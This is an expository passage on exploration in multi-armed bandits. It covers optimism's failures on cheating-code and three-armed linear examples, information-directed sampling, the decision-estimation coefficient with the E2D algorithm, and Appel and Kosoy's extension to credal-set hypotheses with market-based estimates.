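*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) describes a noisy version called the cheating code. Besides $A$ ordinary arms, there are $\log_2 A$ cheating arms. Each cheating arm has a mean reward of 0 or −1, which gives one binary digit of the best arm's number, so 20 of them are enough for about a million ordinary arms. An agent that pulls each cheating arm a few times has regret that is nearly logarithmic in $A$, whereas UCB's regret is of order $\sqrt{AN}$ over $N$ rounds.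 The example comes partly from *Crush Optimism with Pessimism* (Jun and Zhang, 2020), which proves that in its version the exploration with the least regret uses only the cheating arms.

Russo and Van Roy also give a less contrived case. One of 1,024 features has weight 1 and the others have weight 0. An arm can be a single feature or an equal mixture of several, and a mixture of $k$ features gives a reward of $1/k$ if it includes the right one. Under every hypothesis, the best arm is a single feature, so the optimist tests them one at a time. If all features are equally likely, a mixture of half of them has the same expected reward as a single feature, since $\tfrac12\times\tfrac1{512}=\tfrac1{1024}$. Testing half of the remaining features each round finds the right one in ten rounds, with no loss of expected reward in the first round.

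### Three arms that defeat optimism

An ordinary linear bandit can have the same problem. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2016), in *The End of Optimism?*, use three arms with two features each, such as (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.99, 0.02). The true weights are 1 and 0, so the arms' mean rewards are 1, 0 and 0.99. Each reward includes noise with a standard deviation of 1.

The arm (0.99, 0.02) would be better than (1, 0) if the second weight were above 0.5, so the agent has to rule that out. Pulling (0, 1) measures the second weight directly and loses 1 unit of reward. Pulling (0.99, 0.02) loses only 0.01, but the second weight's effect on the reward is 50 times smaller, so the pull gives 2,500 times less information. Per unit of lost reward, (0, 1) is therefore 25 times as informative.

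An optimist pulls (0, 1) only while the second weight might be as high as 1, since the arm can't be the best otherwise. Ruling out 1 takes a quarter of the pulls needed to rule out 0.5, and the optimist must get the rest of the evidence from the third arm, (0.99, 0.02). Even with very narrow confidence intervals, the optimist's regret grows as about $152\ln N$, of which $150\ln N$ comes from the third arm. Lattimore and Szepesvári's formula for the lowest achievable rate gives $8\ln N$. Moving the third arm closer to the first worsens the optimist's rate but doesn't change the lowest achievable rate.

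They prove that for any optimistic algorithm with a confidence ellipsoid of the usual size, there is a three-armed bandit of this kind on which its long-run regret exceeds the optimum by an arbitrarily large factor. They give a similar argument for posterior sampling. Their own algorithm makes a few pulls to estimate the gaps between arms, then calculates and makes the set of pulls that would confirm these gaps with the least regret. If the estimates then change too much, it discards its data and switches to UCB. They call this strategy "extraordinarily naive" and leave a practical version to later work.

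Lattimore and Szepesvári concede that optimism is close to optimal in the worst case. Suppose the horizon $N$ is a million rounds and the third arm is (0.9955, 0.009). An optimist pulls that arm in nearly every round and loses about 4,500 units, while the formula for the best algorithm gives a loss of about 110. But a loss of 4,500 is of order $\sqrt{N}$ up to logarithms, and on some linear bandits no algorithm can do better than $\sqrt{N}$. A worst-case guarantee compares the optimist only with what is possible on the hardest bandit in the class, and this bandit is far easier. The difference also takes time to appear. With the arm (0.99, 0.02), the optimist loses little more than 0.01 per round for the first 180,000 rounds or so.

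This defence works for ordinary bandits, linear bandits and Markov decision processes with few states, where optimistic algorithms match the lower bounds up to logarithmic or modest factors. It fails for the naming arm and the cheating code, where an optimistic algorithm's worst case is exponentially worse than that of an agent willing to pull an arm it knows to be bad.

### Paying for information

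Russo and Van Roy's alternative, information-directed sampling, starts from a prior over hypotheses. For any way $p$ of choosing an arm at random, let $\Delta(p)$ be the expected regret of the next round and $g(p)$ the expected information gain about which arm is best. They measure this gain as the expected fall in entropy, which is 10 bits when 1,024 arms are equally likely to be the best. The agent chooses the $p$ that minimises

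$$\Psi(p)=\frac{\Delta(p)^2}{g(p)}.$$

In the example with 1,024 arms, pulling an ordinary arm has an expected regret of 0.999 and an expected gain of about 0.011 bits, for a ratio of about 89. Pulling the naming arm has a regret of 1 and a gain of 10 bits, for a ratio of 0.1. The agent therefore pulls the naming arm first and the paying arm from then on.

If the ratio never exceeds $\Psi$, the regret of each round is at most $\sqrt{\Psi g}$, so a round can have large regret only if it is informative. The expected gains can't add up to more than the initial entropy $H$, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the total expected regret over $N$ rounds is at most $\sqrt{\Psi HN}$.

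Information-directed sampling counts only information about which arm is best. Suppose a shop can show a customer any selection from its catalogue, and the customer always takes the item she likes most. The best selection is the full catalogue, whatever her tastes are. An agent that valued all information about her tastes might hide her favourite item to learn which one she likes second best, then hide that one too. These experiments give no information about which selection is best, so information-directed sampling shows the full catalogue.

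*Indexed Minimum Empirical Divergence-Based Algorithms for Linear Bandits* (2024) tested the rule on the three-armed problem. The rule had much lower regret than LinUCB and posterior sampling, and so did the paper's own algorithms, whose scores resemble the ratio $\Psi$.

But the rule accounts only for the next round. *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) describes an arm that gives no information about which arm is best until it has been pulled twice, so a rule based on immediate gain never pulls it. The original version also does not include discounting. *Information-directed sampling for bandits* (Hirling, Nicoletti and Celani, 2025) extends it to discounted rewards with a modified measure of information and an extra parameter that has to be tuned.

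### The decision-estimation coefficient

Foster, Kakade and colleagues (2021), in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*, compare regret with information without using a prior. Their agent has an estimate $\hat h$ of the environment, and each hypothesis $h$ gives a distribution $h(x)$ of outcomes for each arm $x$. As before, $v_h(x)$ is the arm's expected reward under $h$ and $V_h$ is the promise of $h$. The decision-estimation coefficient is

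$$\mathrm{dec}_\gamma(\hat h)=\min_p\,\max_{h\in\mathcal H}\;\mathbb E_{x\sim p}\Big[V_h-v_h(x)-\gamma\,\delta\big(h(x),\hat h(x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\delta(P,Q)=1-\sum_y\sqrt{P(y)Q(y)}$ is the squared Hellinger distance, which is 0 if two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common. The number $\gamma$ sets how much regret the agent accepts for a given amount of evidence. Foster and colleagues use twice this distance, which only rescales $\gamma$.

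If the coefficient is small, the agent has a single way of choosing arms such that, for every hypothesis, either its regret would be low if that hypothesis were true, or the outcome helps to distinguish that hypothesis from the estimate. The optimist's argument applies only to the hypothesis it acts on. This guarantee covers the true hypothesis directly, so the agent can pull an arm that no hypothesis recommends.

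The corresponding algorithm, Estimation-to-Decisions (E2D), updates its estimate in each round, finds the minimising $p$ and draws an arm from it. If $\hat h_n$ is the estimate in round $n$ and $\mathrm{dec}_\gamma$ is the largest coefficient for any estimate, applying the definition to the true hypothesis $h^*$ and adding up the rounds gives

$$\text{Regret}(N)\;\le\; N\,\mathrm{dec}_\gamma+\gamma\sum_{n=1}^N\mathbb E\,\delta\big(h^*(x_n),\hat h_n(x_n)\big).$$

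For a finite class, a good estimator keeps the last sum below about $\ln|\mathcal H|$.

With the naming arm, the coefficient is at most $4/\gamma$ for every $\gamma \geq 4$, however many ordinary arms there are. Let the estimate be a mixture in which arm $i$ is the paying arm with probability $w_i$, and let $j$ be the arm with the highest probability. The agent pulls the naming arm with probability $4/\gamma$ and arm $j$ otherwise.

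- If arm $j$ is the paying one, the agent loses 1 only when it pulls the naming arm, so its expected regret is $4/\gamma$.
- If another arm $i$ is the paying one, the regret is at most 1. But $w_i$ is at most ½, so the naming arm's outcome has a distance of at least $1-\sqrt{1/2}\approx0.29$ from the estimate. Multiplied by $\gamma$ and by the probability $4/\gamma$, this is about 1.17, which more than offsets the regret.

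Suppose there is no naming arm and the estimate gives each of 1,024 arms the same chance of being the one that gives the reward. The agent can do no better than pull an arm at random. Its regret is then 0.999. The average distance is only about 0.0014, because most pulls return 0, as the estimate predicts. At $\gamma = 100$ the coefficient is therefore at least 0.86, compared with at most 0.04 when the naming arm is available.

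This difference appears only because the estimate may be a mixture. If the estimate is the single hypothesis that arm 7 gives a reward, the agent can pull arm 7, which either gives a reward of 1 or refutes the estimate, so the naming arm adds nothing. *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (Foster, Golowich and Han, 2023) proves that the coefficient must allow mixtures to correctly describe how difficult learning is.

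The resulting regret bound is loose for such an easy problem. Over a million rounds with 1,024 arms, the best choice of $\gamma$ gives a bound of about 10,500, ten times the most an optimist could lose. Foster and Rakhlin derive a similar bound for the cheating code, where the coefficient is of order $\log_2(A)/\gamma$. They also report that a refinement of E2D reduces the regret itself to about $\log_2 A$.

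The coefficient is of order $A/\gamma$ in an ordinary bandit with $A$ arms, and of order $1/\gamma$ if every pull reveals all the arms' rewards. For ordinary bandits, Foster and Rakhlin give the best $p$ exactly when distance is measured by squared differences in mean reward. The probability of pulling an arm falls as its estimated gap from the best arm grows. With two arms, a gap of 0.1 and $\gamma = 100$, the agent pulls the apparently worse arm about 2.4 per cent of the time.

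Optimism is one way to keep the coefficient small. Foster and Rakhlin show that if the agent considers only surviving hypotheses, pulling the arm with the highest upper limit bounds the coefficient by that arm's exploration bonus plus $1/(4\gamma)$. This works well when bonuses shrink quickly, but they may stay near 1 for hundreds of rounds when the agent is searching for the only arm that gives a reward. The coefficient can also be small when the eluder dimension is huge. For example, if the reward is 1 minus a ReLU of a weighted sum of $D$ features, the eluder dimension is exponential in $D$, but the coefficient is at most of order $D^4/\gamma$, up to logarithmic factors.

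Foster, Golowich and Han's version of the coefficient replaces the penalty with a limit. It considers only hypotheses whose average distance from the estimate, on the arms the agent pulls, is at most $\varepsilon^2$, and measures how much regret the agent could have under any of them. Up to logarithms, every algorithm has regret of at least $N$ times this coefficient at $\varepsilon=\sqrt{1/N}$ for some hypothesis in the class, and an improved E2D has regret of at most $N$ times the coefficient at $\varepsilon=\sqrt{\ln|\mathcal H|/N}$. The remaining gap between the bounds comes from estimation.

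### Hypotheses with credal sets

Appel and Kosoy extend this theory to robust bandits. They change the measure of distance, because an estimate can be consistent with a credal set without matching it exactly. The distance from a distribution $P$ to a credal set, written $\delta(P\to h(x))$, is the distance from $P$ to the nearest distribution in the set. For example, if an arm's estimated probability of giving reward 1 is 0.8, the distance is 0 to the credal set "at least 0.7" and about 0.01 to "at least 0.9".

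They also measure regret with the reward the agent expects under its estimate, since $h$ gives only a lower limit on what an arm will pay. The coefficient becomes

$$\min_p\,\max_{h\in\mathcal H}\;\mathbb E_{x\sim p}\Big[V_h-v_{\hat h}(x)-\gamma\,\delta\big(\hat h(x)\to h(x)\big)\Big].$$

Suppose arm B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 under two hypotheses, h1 and h2. Arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability at least 0.6 under h1 and at least 0.2 under h2. The promised expected reward is thus 0.6 under h1 and 0.5 under h2. The agent estimates that A gives the reward with probability 0.3, but it hasn't yet refuted h1. An optimistic agent pulls A in every round until it refutes h1.

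If the agent instead pulls A with probability $q$, its expected reward under the estimate is $0.5-0.2q$, which is $0.1+0.2q$ below what h1 promises and $0.2q$ below what h2 promises. The distance at A is about 0.047 for h1 and 0 for h2. At $\gamma=100$, the best $q$ is about 0.021, so the agent pulls A about once in 47 rounds.

Refuting h1 takes about as many pulls of A either way, so spreading them out doesn't reduce the reward lost in testing. The method has an advantage when another arm provides the same evidence with a smaller loss of reward. If a third arm gave an average reward of 0.45 and showed what reward A would have given, the agent would use it to test h1, losing 0.05 per pull instead of 0.2. An optimist would never pull that arm, because it isn't the best under either hypothesis.

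### The fuzzy coefficient and what it settles

Foster, Golowich and Han's limit on the distance did not generalise well, because Appel and Kosoy could not bound the regret for hypotheses just beyond it. They therefore soften it. In their fuzzy coefficient, an opponent gives the hypotheses weights $\mu$ that add up to at most 1:

$$\mathrm{dec}^f_\varepsilon(\hat h)=\min_p\,\max_\mu\left\{\mathbb E_{h\sim\mu,\,x\sim p}\big[V_h-v_{\hat h}(x)\big]\;:\;\mathbb E_{h\sim\mu,\,x\sim p}\,\delta\big(\hat h(x)\to h(x)\big)\le\varepsilon^2\right\}.$$

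If a hypothesis's average distance is $2\varepsilon^2$, the opponent can give it a weight of ½, so half of its regret counts, whereas none would count under the hard limit. For compact classes, the fuzzy coefficient equals the smallest value, over all $\gamma$, of the penalised coefficient (or 0 if that is negative) plus $\gamma\varepsilon^2$, so the agent doesn't have to choose $\gamma$ separately.

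Over $N$ rounds, the regret of Appel and Kosoy's version of E2D is at most $2N$ times the largest fuzzy coefficient, plus the total amount by which the estimates overstate the reward and a small allowance for failure. The algorithm sets $\varepsilon^2$ to the limit on the total estimation error divided by $N$. With a thousand hypotheses, finitely many outcomes, a million rounds and a failure risk of 0.001, that limit is 14.5, and the total overstatement is at most about 5,400, or half a per cent per round.

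Their lower bound is weaker than the one for ordinary hypotheses. The table compares the two bounds for three rates at which the coefficient might shrink, ignoring estimation and logarithms.

| Coefficient proportional to | Upper bound on regret | Lower bound on regret |
|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$ | $N^{1/2}$ | not covered |
| $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ | $N^{3/4}$ | $N^{1/2}$ |
| $\varepsilon^{1/3}$ | $N^{5/6}$ | $N^{3/4}$ |

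The bounds determine which classes are learnable, meaning that some algorithm has regret of order $N^p$ with $p$ below 1, though they don't determine the best rate. If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of $\varepsilon$, E2D achieves such regret, provided the estimation errors also grow more slowly than $N$. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every positive power of $\varepsilon$, as $1/\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ does, no algorithm can achieve it.

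### Beliefs as market odds

The estimates are the odds in Appel and Kosoy's betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who stays out if the odds already lie in the hypothesis's credal set and otherwise bets on the nearest distribution in the set. Suppose the odds give a reward of 1 a probability of 0.5, and the hypothesis says the probability is at least 0.9. The bet then multiplies the bettor's capital by about 1.45 if the reward is 1 and by about 0.55 if it is 0. The bet is fair at the market's odds, but if the hypothesis is true, the capital grows by at least 36 per cent on average.

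To keep total wealth constant, the market sets its odds to minimize the average distance from the bettors' credal sets, weighted by each bettor's wealth. It also shifts the odds slightly towards low-reward outcomes, to account for the bettor who profits when the market overstates the reward.

Appel and Kosoy took the idea of a market partly from Garrabrant induction, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues' method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved. It treats probabilities as market prices and sets them so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. In both methods, a belief is acceptable if no bettor in a given class can keep making money from it. Appel and Kosoy add the choice of action, which determines which bets the market can settle.

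### Two applications and their cost

For robust bandits with linear equations and finitely many outcomes, the method has a regret of order

$$\left(\frac1S+1\right)R\,D_Z\sqrt{D_W N},$$

up to logarithms, where the symbols have the same meaning as in the bound for IUCB. The coefficient contributes one factor of $\sqrt{D_Z}$ and estimation the other.

The second application is to robust Markov decision processes, where each hypothesis gives a credal set of rewards and next states for every state, action and step. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, Appel and Kosoy obtain a regret bound of order $H\sqrt{S^3AK}$, up to logarithms. The best earlier bound was of order $H^2(SAK^2)^{1/3}$, but it has an extra factor of $H$ because it allows larger total rewards per episode. Without that factor, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is lower once $K$ exceeds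 $S^7A$, which is 40 million episodes for ten states and four actions.

Like an optimistic algorithm, Appel and Kosoy's algorithm discards hypotheses that fit the data too badly and measures its regret against the rewards that hypotheses predict, but it never commits to one hypothesis. In each round it must find a set of probabilities for the arms that works for every weighting of the surviving hypotheses, and it needs market odds for every arm. In a decision process, each complete policy counts as an arm, so with ten states, four actions and ten steps there are $4^{100}$ deterministic policies alone.

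Appel and Kosoy don't give an efficient way to do this, and they leave open whether any polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret of order $\sqrt K$ in robust decision processes. Such an algorithm exists for the equivalent two-player games, but it requires the agent to see the opponent's moves. In one of their examples, a robot learns among people. To use the algorithm, it would have to observe every choice that its hypotheses leave open. Kosoy and Pathak's fast 2026 algorithm, which applies when the sets of arms and outcomes are balls, goes back to pulling the arm with the highest optimistic score.
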